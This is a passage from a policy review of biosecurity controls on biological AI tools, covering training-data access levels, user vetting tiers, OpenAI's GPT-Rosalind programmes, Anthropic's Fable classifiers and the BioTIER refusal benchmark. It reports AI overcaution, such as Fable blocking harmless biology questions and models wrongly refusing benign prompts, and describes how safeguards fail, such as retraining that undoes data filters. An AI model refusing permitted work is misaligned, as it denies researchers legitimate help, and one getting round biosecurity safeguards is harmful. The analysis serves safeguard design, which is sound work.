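| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on how much a user can download |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, stability and evasion of diagnosis, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
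| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, and resistance to immunity or treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants become more dangerous than known natural strains, in virus families that could cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand and the strictest monitoring, in a secure research environment |

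In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers already work this way with patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop scientists from taking out the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, so whether a developer could publish a model would depend on the level of its training data. They acknowledge that the existing examples don't involve training large AI models, and that environments with enough computing power would be expensive.

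They expect the levels to make some models easier to release. If the data needed to make an open model dangerous are secured, there is less reason to withhold the model.

The higher levels mostly protect functional data, meaning measurements that link a virus's genetic sequence to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs such data to predict traits like transmissibility, because the link is too complex to work out from sequences alone. But they also note that several models already predict how well a virus will thrive using only sequences. If larger models can do the same for more dangerous traits, the controls on BDL-3 and BDL-4 will protect much less, and the levels will need revising.

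The rules would also apply only to new data. Public databases already hold many viral sequences, so BDL-1 would do little to stop someone training a model on them. The upper levels are more promising because functional data are scarcer and producing more takes costly laboratory work. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so that scientists could respond quickly. That is sensible, but scientists can't take the data back when the outbreak ends.

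Assigning a level may also be difficult. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies as too vague for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated" to result from an experiment, but their own definitions cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something dangerous. They describe the levels as preliminary and want an independent board to turn them into objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two laboratories could assign the same dataset to different levels.

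### Leaving out viral data

Some developers already limit what their tools learn by removing viral data before training. The open version of ESM3 provides some of the best evidence that this works, because its developers also trained a version without the filter. Rivera reports that comparing the two confirms that the filtered version is weaker on viral predictions, as the company had said. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2, whose developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, performed poorly on the same kind of prediction for viruses that infect humans.

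The filter's effect doesn't last if someone trains the model further. As with the first version of Evo, researchers soon tested this on Evo 2. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained it on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The retrained model was better than the original filtered model at predicting viral sequences held back from training. It was also better at predicting which variants of a known virus would escape immunity. Developers therefore can't treat the filter as permanent once the weights are public. The test compared the retrained model with the filtered one, so it doesn't show whether the extra training restored everything the filter had removed. It also doesn't show that the model could design a working virus.

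The filter might still deter people who lack the skill to retrain a model. But it is least likely to stop the capable, well-resourced groups that Moulange and colleagues expected to misuse these tools first. And if one person publishes a retrained model, others can use it without knowing how to train one. Rivera therefore recommends filtering as a secondary measure, effective only when the developer also controls access to the weights. A developer who controls access needs the filter less, though it would still offer some protection if the access checks failed.

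### Choosing between the criteria

| Criterion | Ease of measurement | Closeness to risk | Resistance to evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High, since developers can calculate it before training | Low | Low, since small or retrained models stay under the line |
| Misuse-relevant capability | Low, since few tests exist and the best may be unsafe to run | Highest of the three, though someone still has to make the design | Moderate, since a weak test or later training can hide an ability |
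| Training data | Moderate, since developers know what they used but may disagree about its level | Moderate | High for new data in a secure environment, low for data already public |

The final decision should be based on a tool's capability, because capability is closest to the harm. Testing all 1,131 tools thoroughly would be unrealistic, though, so developers need a quicker way to decide which ones to test. Training data is one criterion. A tool trained on functional data about human viruses should be tested before release, even if it is small. But a rule based only on data could miss RFdiffusion, which was trained on protein structures in general, so a tool's purpose should count as well. Any tool built to do something on Pannu's list, or to design new proteins of any kind, should require at least a brief assessment. A compute threshold could be added for large general-purpose models.

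None of these criteria would stop another group from building a similar tool. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code and limited users to ten submissions a day, other scientists protested in an open letter that nobody could evaluate it properly. They also warned that researchers would waste effort recreating it, as OpenFold's developers had done with AlphaFold 2. Restricting access to a tool that is cheap to build may delay misuse only until someone copies it. Restrictions are more useful for tools that depend on data others can't easily obtain, which is another reason to secure new functional data before it spreads.

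Testing before release remains largely voluntary. By April 2025, 186 people had signed commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design, which include evaluating tools for safety and security concerns before release. Pannu and colleagues, two of whom signed, note that the commitments don't define which capabilities count as dangerous. Rivera wanted the US government to require such tests for federally funded tools that meet a narrow definition of risky research, but the policy it adopted in July 2026 doesn't cover most purely computational work. He also suggested that the Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models for academics who can't afford to control access.

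## Tiers of access and the vetting of users

A developer that restricts access to a tool still has to decide who may use it. A large company can give that job to its compliance department, but a university laboratory may have to leave it to a doctoral student. Carter and Butchello wrote a framework for managed access, which depends on checks of the user, the purpose or both. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. They interviewed developers and funders who had tried or considered such checks, then 15 other experts, and presented a draft at a workshop in September 2025. The framework therefore reflects informed opinion about which checks are reasonable, but includes no test of whether they would stop a malicious applicant.

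### Four levels of risk

The framework sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk. For each level, the table gives an example and shows who may use the tool, depending on whether the developer shares the full model or provides access through an API.

| Level | Example | Full model (code, data and weights) | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
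| 2, low | A general model trained on a wide range of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a virus commonly used in gene therapy so that it evades existing immunity, and that is unlikely to work for other viruses | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
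| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To assign a tool a level, its developer works through a list of misuse scenarios adapted from the Global Risk Index and assesses how much the tool could help someone carry them out. New experimental data, especially about pathogens, can raise the level because it may let a model do things that no other model can. The level can also rise if a model can produce working designs that differ greatly from anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms and so has more possible misuses.

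Carter and Butchello don't say how much each factor counts. Breadth evidently matters less than a specific worrying ability, since their level 3 example works for little beyond one kind of virus, while their level 2 example works across most forms of life. But two careful developers could still put the same tool at different levels, which would determine whether a user had to give a reason before downloading it.

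A tool's level can also rise after its release. The general model in the table is rated low partly because nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory. Successful tests, like those of the virus genomes written with the Evo models, can justify a higher level, but by then people already have copies that the developer distributed under the lower one.

### Why hosting a tool lowers the bar

From level 2 upwards, users who accept API access instead of the full model face the checks that the framework sets for the full model one level down. The checks are lighter because the developer keeps control over a hosted tool. An API can also reach more people, because users don't need their own computing power or the skill to run the code.

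Developers can also release a tool in parts. Code alone may be enough for reviewers to judge a new method. A competent group that also has the training data can rebuild the model if it can pay for the computing. Releasing the code and weights together gives users the finished tool.

Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer has to rely on a licence. The licence would let users share a level 2 tool only with other identified, legitimate users, and would forbid sharing at levels 3 and 4. Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a signature on the licence instead of a click. They also suggest letting people work with the weights in a protected environment that prevents export. A licence is more likely to deter a university than someone planning an epidemic, so the protected environment is the better choice at level 4.

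Under the one-level discount, only people who want to download a level 4 tool have to document a project. Someone who uses the same tool through an API has to give a reason but not prove it, so safety depends on the developer noticing suspicious use. Carter and Butchello themselves call many of the methods for detecting such use underdeveloped. Until those methods improve, developers should ask for a documented project before giving anyone access to a level 4 tool.

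### One applicant at three levels

Suppose a biologist leaves her university and starts a five-person vaccine laboratory in a rented building. She has registered a company and put up a simple website. Her staff use free webmail addresses, and the laboratory has no biosafety committee and no backing from a well-known institution.

A user without an institutional email address can use a level 2 tool through an API without any checks. If she wants the weights, the developer first checks automatically that her email address or phone number works, then looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. An institutional email address is the easiest proof of that link, but the framework also accepts membership of a relevant group, a reasonable explanation, or a website if the developer has never heard of the institution. A person reading her application would probably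 approve it within minutes, but a web form that rejects webmail addresses would block it before anyone saw her explanation.

At level 3, she gets API access after the same checks. To download the tool, she also has to give stronger proof of her identity, through a phone or video call or a government document. The developer then checks that she belongs to the scientific community, using her publications, conference talks or record on ORCID, a public register of researchers. Her papers from university should be enough. Her technician has never published, so he has to rely on the company's stated mission or a reasonable explanation. The developer may also ask her to complete a training course on preventing misuse, if one exists.

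She can still use the API if she passes the level 3 checks, but she gets stuck at level 4. Before releasing the weights, the developer would want to see a grant or other funding documents, evidence that her institution supports or oversees the project, and confirmation from someone else there who knows the plans. She is funding the work from her savings, and she runs the institution herself. Only her employees can confirm her plans, and their word is worth much less than a university department head's. A careful reviewer would probably refuse the download and offer her the API. That would be fair if the developer has an API, but many academic developers can't afford one.

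An impostor could invent the same company. A website and a company registration cost little, and anyone can write a reasonable explanation, so the flexible criteria that admit the honest biologist would also admit the impostor. A publication record, which takes years to build, and the word of an independent colleague are harder to fake, but a newcomer often has neither. It is therefore hard for a developer to make these checks both fairer and stricter.

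### How DNA companies check their customers

Most of these checks come from companies that make synthetic DNA. When a customer orders a sequence that doesn't resemble any pathogen or toxin, good practice is to check that the customer belongs to an institution, much as a developer would before releasing a level 2 tool. When the sequence does resemble one, the company checks the customer's identity, scientific background and purpose more closely. It often also asks for documents proving the institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. The framework doesn't require either of these, even at level 4.

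Carter and Butchello argue for lighter vetting because an AI tool supplies a design but no materials. This argument is convincing for most tools. They accept that it doesn't hold for a tool connected to laboratory robots, which may need additional oversight.

A DNA synthesis company also has more information than an AI developer when it decides whether to approve a request. It can see the exact sequence, so it can match its checks to the order, and it can refuse one order while continuing to fill others. A developer approves a user before seeing the requests that user will make over the following months. It can still examine each request if the user works through an API, but once it has approved a download, it can't check or refuse later uses of the model.

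An attacker who designs something with an AI tool may still have to order the DNA, so the DNA supplier's checks can reinforce the AI developer's. If each lets through 20% of impostors and they fail independently, only 4% get past both. But both rely on much the same evidence, so a fake company that satisfies the developer may also satisfy the supplier, and the share could stay close to 20%. The supplier adds most when it checks something the developer didn't, such as the sequence itself or the biosafety officer's signature.

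### OpenAI's routes to access

OpenAI runs several biology programmes for vetted users. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the best known in April, for large business customers in the United States. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure setting. In September OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

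Vetting for OpenAI's biology model now mainly changes which questions the model will answer. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released in June, by training its general model GPT-5.5 further. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. The two models differ only in the limits on their answers and in who may use them. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. So on about a fifth of the questions, an approved customer gets an answer where an ordinary user gets a refusal. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

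GPT-Rosalind-6 also refused more often than its predecessor, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused only 1.8% of the same questions. Approved customers can still use the older model for existing work, although it did much worse on OpenAI's tests of useful science. In medicinal chemistry, for example, it scored 28.9%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-Rosalind-6.

The table lists the routes by which a biologist can apply.

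| Route | Who can apply | What they have to show | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission | OpenAI's general models for approved biology work |
| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with a business agreement | The organisation's identity, its research and its intended use | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with additional safeguards |
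| Rosalind Research | The same | The same, with a further review for those moving up from Discovery | GPT-Rosalind-6 and the Research version of 5.5 |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Eligibility and verification, through the head of the laboratory | Free use for a limited time, without the API |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Qualified teams worldwide | A project proposal, with sections on biosecurity and access controls | Free use through the API |
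| Government access | Selected US agencies and allied partners | An approved public health or biodefence mission | GPT-Rosalind |

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out the steps for applying through the main route. Someone authorised to represent the organisation verifies it and describes the research. If OpenAI approves, a verified owner or administrator accepts the terms, activates the model and chooses which staff may use it. Approval of one university laboratory doesn't extend to other departments, even if they share an email domain. During the preview, the applicant also had to pass a government identity check, according to OpenAI's *Request access* form.

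The separate tier for general models also has demanding requirements. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who watches for them. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. OpenAI can suspend or end their access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Most customers must also cover certain claims against OpenAI if someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. A large drug company already has staff and insurance for this, but the five-person laboratory would have to appoint one of its own scientists to monitor the others.

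OpenAI has added two access routes, an academic plan and a biodefence programme, that help applicants with less money. It launched the academic plan on 15 October 2026 with the announcement *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The plan offers up to 30 user accounts for up to 12 months, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The biodefence programme began in May and pays for projects such as outbreak modelling and early detection. One of its first partners, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is building software to screen DNA orders, so the restricted model may also help strengthen DNA suppliers' checks.

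OpenAI offered federal agencies early access at the same time. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, notes that just over a week earlier, President Trump had postponed an order that would have created a federal review of the most powerful models before release. OpenAI therefore set the terms on which agencies could use its model.

### Who is left out, and what they are told

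A scientist with no organisation has no obvious way to get access to GPT-Rosalind. A university laboratory in Nairobi or Lima can't use the academic plan. It could apply as a paying institution or propose a biodefence project, but neither option is much use to a group studying an inherited disease on a small budget. OpenAI also bars approved customers from building the model into products for outsiders, so a better-funded partner couldn't give such a group access through its own service.

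OpenAI's application forms and help page give no figures for how many applicants it refuses or why, so outsiders can't tell whether refusals are rare or common, or whether small and foreign institutions fare worse. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* page says the company receives too many proposals to give detailed feedback on those it doesn't approve, though applicants may revise and resubmit. For the main route, the help page directs questions to the decision notice or customer support and describes no appeal.

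OpenAI may have a reason to keep some of this private, because impostors would learn what to change from a detailed account of why it refused people. But it could publish the total number of applications and approvals by country and type of institution, and the typical wait, without helping anyone to cheat.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have trusted access programmes. Anthropic's can help genuine virologists whose questions Fable would otherwise pass to an older model.

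Carter and Butchello describe a simpler arrangement for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a version of the model online, but only people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. In form, this matches the framework's rule for a level 2 tool. If AlphaFold 3 belongs at level 1, where the framework's example is a rather similar protein model, the arrangement is stricter than the framework requires.

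But the line between commercial and non-commercial users has little to do with biosecurity. These terms allow a careless university laboratory to download the weights but not a vaccine company with excellent security. Carter and Butchello note that companies often weigh both business interests and the potential for misuse when they design such tiers. Outsiders therefore shouldn't assume that every restriction is a safety measure, or that someone who passed a licensing check can be trusted with a dangerous tool.

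### Identity and intent

A passport shows who applicants are, and an email address suggests where they work, but neither shows what they plan to do. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tool, one of them intends harm, and a good set of checks has an 80% chance of stopping that person but wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else. The checks would turn away about 500 honest applicants and probably the attacker too. Almost everyone refused would be honest, even with checks this good, which is a strong argument for giving refused applicants a second look.

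Approval is also weak evidence that an applicant is safe. The chance that any given applicant was the attacker was 1 in 10,000 before the checks, and it is about 1 in 47,500 among those approved. This reduction is worthwhile, but not nearly enough to justify no longer monitoring approved users.

Identity checks also deter misuse, which these numbers don't measure. People who have given their real names know that investigators could trace misuse to them, and some would-be attackers will never apply. Nobody can count the attackers who never apply, so even if a developer's checks work, it can't easily show that they do.

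### Shared accounts and trusted insiders

Most programmes approve an organisation and let it choose the individual users. OpenAI forbids customers to share credentials, but relies on each customer to enforce this among its own staff. A programme that was safe as a small trial may not stay safe as it grows, because the risk of an incident rises with the number of users. In a hypothetical programme of 300 laboratories with 30 users each, if each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing an account or letting it fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 59%. With 30 laboratories, it would be about 9%.

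Insiders are harder to screen out, because the checks are designed to approve people with scientific training and a respectable employer. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory. Someone in that position could probably have met every requirement at level 4, including a funded project and a colleague to vouch for it.

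OpenAI's two Rosalind tiers show how vetting can weaken other protections. According to its help page, OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, the tier with the newest model. The company evidently trusts organisations more after a more demanding review. That makes sense if the main danger is an impostor, but it means that a malicious insider at a genuine institution would face lighter monitoring on the tier that could help them most.

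### Why well-known institutions do better

Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-resourced institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. The effect can be large even when most applicants are approved. Suppose 8,000 honest applicants work at well-known institutions and 2,000 do not. If a developer wrongly refuses 1% of the first group and 20% of the second, it turns away 80 people from the first and 400 from the second. The overall error rate is only 4.8%, but the second group makes up a fifth of the applicants and receives five-sixths of the wrongful refusals.

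Informal vetting can unintentionally exclude researchers. One small foundation that Carter and Butchello studied shares biological datasets mostly with people it already knows, so it has never felt a need for formal checks. This is cheap and probably quite secure, but a researcher with no contacts at the foundation may never hear that the data exist.

Some scientists have good reason to avoid identity checks. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that researchers may not want to reveal what they work on, for fear of funding cuts or intimidation. Developers who treat reluctance to give details as a warning sign will sometimes penalise people for living under a hostile government.

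### Better review, shared platforms and monitoring

The simplest remedy is to have a person make the decision. One interviewee wanted this instead of purely automatic checks. The invented biologist's explanation, for example, only helps if someone reads it. A person can also ring a referee or accept unusual evidence. But if each application takes 20 minutes, 1,000 applications take about 333 hours, or roughly nine weeks of full-time work. Carter and Butchello doubt that some academic developers could keep up even the basic level 2 checks as staff come and go. Reviewers may also be inconsistent, or favour applicants who resemble them. Written criteria and a record of each decision would at least let someone check for both problems.

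Developers could share the work of vetting users through a platform that hosts many tools, so that each user needs to be vetted only once. A funder or research network could run one for its own community, where a grant or an existing collaboration already shows that a user is legitimate. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to such a platform for its biological AI tools. An independent platform could serve a wider public and would suit lower-risk tools with many users.

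Such a platform would be expensive to build and maintain, and people would have to trust its operator. US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they have the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures to do the job, but some foreign scientists might find it difficult to use a platform run by the American government. An impostor who got past a shared platform's vetting could also reach every tool at that level, and an honest applicant who was wrongly refused would lose access to them all, so the platform would need an appeal process more than any single developer does.

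Monitoring after approval is the best safeguard against insiders and shared accounts, because it tracks behaviour instead of credentials. Even simple measures help, such as watching for an unusual number or pattern of requests and rechecking heavy users. A developer can also flag requests that don't fit the approved project, such as when a group approved for plant research starts asking about a human virus. Anthropic showed when it blocked the scientists in September 2026 that a company will act on what people do with its models, whatever their profession.

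Honest users such as drug companies may not want an AI company to keep records of their closely guarded research, but a developer that keeps no records can't look back for a pattern of misuse that built up over months. A sensible compromise is to require record-keeping for access to the most dangerous capabilities and strictly limit who may read the records. Monitoring would also help small laboratories, because a developer that can watch for misuse and withdraw access can take a chance on an unfamiliar applicant, starting with limited use and allowing more as the applicant builds a track record. Developers can't monitor use or withdraw access once someone has downloaded a tool's weights, so they should give out the weights of level 4 tools only to people who can't do their projects any other way.

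## Restricting particular answers instead of whole models

A developer can also let everyone use a model but have it decline some biological requests, or answer them only for users who have passed a check. A student can ask how vaccines work, and a vetted virologist can get help with an experiment that the model would not discuss with the student. OpenAI already does this with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, which have the same weights but refuse different proportions of risky questions.

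Developers can train the model itself to refuse risky requests. They can also run a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as too risky. A developer can easily exempt one customer by switching the classifier off for them, without retraining anything. Anthropic, for example, has vetted some users by hand and given them models without the classifiers' restrictions.

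Both methods make two kinds of error. The model may answer a dangerous request (wrong compliance) or decline a harmless one (wrong refusal). A developer could eliminate either error alone by having the model refuse or answer every request, so a useful test has to measure both.

### BioTIER's three sets

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this kind that they built at SecureBio. It has 542 prompts in three sets.

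| Set | Prompts | Typical content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | How to obtain dangerous pathogens or get around biosecurity checks | Nobody, apart from people testing whether developers have removed this knowledge |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | General methods for engineering and measuring viruses | Verified researchers |
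| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about sensitive subjects | Everyone |

The team developed the sets with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, RAND and other specialists. Fifteen people with doctorates in fields such as virology and biosecurity then wrote every prompt by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review, and the team included it only if the reviewers agreed. The writers varied the prompts' tone, length and directness so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

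Agreement among these specialists doesn't settle where the lines belong. Under the recommended policy, models would refuse to answer certain questions for anyone, including questions about predicting how pathogens escape immunity. Vaccine developers also want to make these predictions, but even a vetted vaccine company would get no answer. Marshall and colleagues accept that judging risk is partly subjective and that some borderline cases may remain.

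### How 52 models did

The team tested 52 models from ten developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, and gave each model every prompt ten times. An answer counted as compliance if it provided what the user asked for, even with warnings. The table gives error rates derived from some of the scores from each model's first run. Where it gives a range or an upper limit, Marshall and colleagues reported the result for a group of models.

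| Model | Answered when it should have refused | Refused when it should have answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.1% | 10.6% to 13.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.8% | 2.2% to 4.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | About 2% at most |
| GPT-oss 120B (open weights) | 52.9% | About 2% at most |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.5% | About 2% at most |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open weights) | 94.4% | About 2% at most |

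The most cautious models wrongly refused the most prompts, mostly on sensitive subjects. Sonnet 4.6's rate of 23.7% is equivalent to about 34 of the 144 harmless prompts, only 60 of which concern sensitive subjects such as virology, epidemiology and biosafety. If all 34 refusals were among those 60, the model refused more than half of them. A biosafety officer could find such a model almost useless, even if a plant genetics student might never notice the refusals. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

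SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded". The best evidence comes from a second run of four models on 2 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of wrong compliance had fallen from 54.5% to 26.5%, while its score on harmless prompts had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Google had evidently added a filter outside the model. Over the same period, wrong compliance rose from 32.8% to 47.7% for GPT-5.5 and from 19.8% to 32.0% for Grok 4.20, and barely changed for Opus 4.8. A developer can tighten or loosen its safeguards without changing the model's name, so a score may be out of date within weeks.

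A model that often answers prompts it should refuse isn't necessarily dangerous. BioTIER's error rate combines prompts that models should refuse no matter who asks with prompts that verified researchers may ask. A model that refused all of the first kind and answered all of the second would have an error rate of 37%, and so would a model that made the same number of mistakes spread randomly across both kinds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, refused only 41.1% of the prompts it should have refused, because Anthropic concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models. That is reasonable if Haiku's answers are much less useful to an attacker than those of more capable models, but BioTIER can't show whether they are, because it doesn't check whether answers are correct.

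The results are more useful for finding gaps. One topic, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the cases in which the four most cautious models answered questions they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. A developer who knows this can make a model stricter on that topic alone.

### Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, was available only to a small group of vetted organisations. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about biology, chemistry or certain other subjects, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was notified. Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level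 model for general use* (2026). It also had its own safeguards, so it could still refuse a question passed to it.

Earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow range of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because its models had become better at real scientific work and it was worried about well-resourced attackers. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and acknowledged this was broader than it would have liked. The company said fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any of Fable's classifiers.

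That figure is an average over all users, so it is a poor measure of the effect on biologists. If 3% of sessions are about biology and the classifier interrupts 90% of those, it interrupts only 2.7% of all sessions, but biologists can hardly use the model for their work.

Users soon complained that Fable refused harmless questions, and Claburn (2026) collected their reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. These reports are anecdotal, but an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged that the safeguards were too strict and said the company was working to reduce wrong refusals in biology, according to Silicon Canals.

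Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) says the company chose to launch Fable with almost all biology blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good defence of the launch, since a delay would have left biologists with the older model anyway. It becomes weaker the longer the restriction lasts, because scientists in other fields have the better model in the meantime.

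The August update reduced biology-related switches by about 85%, mostly by allowing health and educational questions. Fable still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 for this purpose. Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because such work is dual-use. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

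At launch, Anthropic promised some biomedical researchers access within weeks. In September, its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals Mythos with safeguards suited to research. Only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point. By November, Anthropic had expanded the programme, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

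The public version still blocks most biology research tasks, but Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. If this figure is comparable with the earlier 85% reduction, only about 9% of the original blocks remain. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The fall in blocks alone can't show that, because a classifier will block less if it gets better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones or if the developer makes it more lenient. Outsiders would need to know what share of the same dangerous requests it caught before and after the change.

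Putting the same model behind two sets of safeguards also means the public version is only as safe as its classifiers. After Fable's launch, US officials feared that someone might get around the classifiers. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. If Anthropic had given the public a less capable model, a classifier failure would have been less dangerous.

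### A million requests

As with identity checks, even an accurate filter stops far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose users send a million biology requests, ten of them malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests but wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, it stops 9.5 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or about one malicious request in every 1,050 flagged.

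The 1% is also an average. If virology made up 1% of legitimate requests, a filter that blocked all virology and nothing else would have the same error rate, but virologists would get no answers to questions about their field.

A developer can usually make the same filter stricter or more lenient. The table adds two more invented settings.

| Setting | Malicious requests caught, out of 10 | Legitimate requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped for each additional malicious one caught |
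|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 8 | About 1,000 | 125 |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 1%) | 9.5 | About 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Strict (catches 99%, wrongly flags 10%) | 9.9 | About 100,000 | 225,000 |

The last column compares each setting with the one above it, and the lenient setting with having no filter. It is the column that matters for choosing a setting. If H is the harm from answering one malicious request and c is the cost of stopping one legitimate request, a stricter setting is worthwhile when:

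H ÷ c > additional legitimate requests stopped ÷ additional malicious requests caught

If each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes of a scientist's time, moving from the lenient setting to the middle one wastes 1,000 hours for each additional malicious request caught. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one wastes 37,500 hours, or about 20 years of one person's full-time work. The middle setting is easy to justify if answering a malicious request could contribute to an epidemic. The strict one needs a much stronger argument, because the middle setting already catches nearly all malicious requests.

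The answer therefore depends on the subject. For a request that could directly help someone cause an outbreak, H may be large enough to justify the strict setting. For a routine laboratory question it probably isn't, even if an attacker might ask the same thing. This is the best reason for sorting requests into sets, as BioTIER does, instead of using one setting for all biology. Sending a blocked request to a weaker model also helps, because an answer from Opus hinders the scientist less than a refusal would.

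BioTIER is too small to measure error rates this low. If a model answered all 144 harmless prompts correctly, its true rate of wrong refusal could still be about 2%, which would mean 20,000 blocked requests in the example. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need to test about 3,000 harmless prompts with no wrong refusals. These prompts should come from real use, since prompts written for a test may not resemble what scientists ask.

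### Exempting verified users

Most of the 10,000 wrongly blocked requests probably come from people whose work resembles what the filter looks for, and many of them could prove who they are. Suppose 90% of these requests come from researchers who could pass a check. If the developer exempts those researchers and keeps the middle setting for everyone else, the number of wrongly blocked requests falls from 10,000 to about 1,000.

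The lenient setting would achieve the same reduction without any vetting, but it would catch only eight of the ten malicious requests. The exemption does better as long as few attackers pass the vetting. If vetted accounts send, on average, one in 20 of the malicious requests, the filter still catches about nine of the ten. If they send two in ten, it catches only 7.6, and relaxing the filter for everyone would have been better. A partial exemption limits this risk by letting vetted users get answers to questions in BioTIER's middle set while the filter still blocks the most dangerous ones.

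Exemptions also make the remaining flags more useful. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each flagged request needs 500 hours to find the few malicious ones among 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false alarms to 1,000 reduces this to about 50 hours, and roughly one flagged request in 110 is then malicious. The developer then has time to investigate flagged requests as well as block them.

Researchers without verification still need a way to correct mistaken blocks. Anthropic asks users to report legitimate work that its classifiers block and uses the reports to narrow the classifiers. This improves them over time but doesn't get the scientist an answer that day.

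### Dangerous projects made of harmless questions

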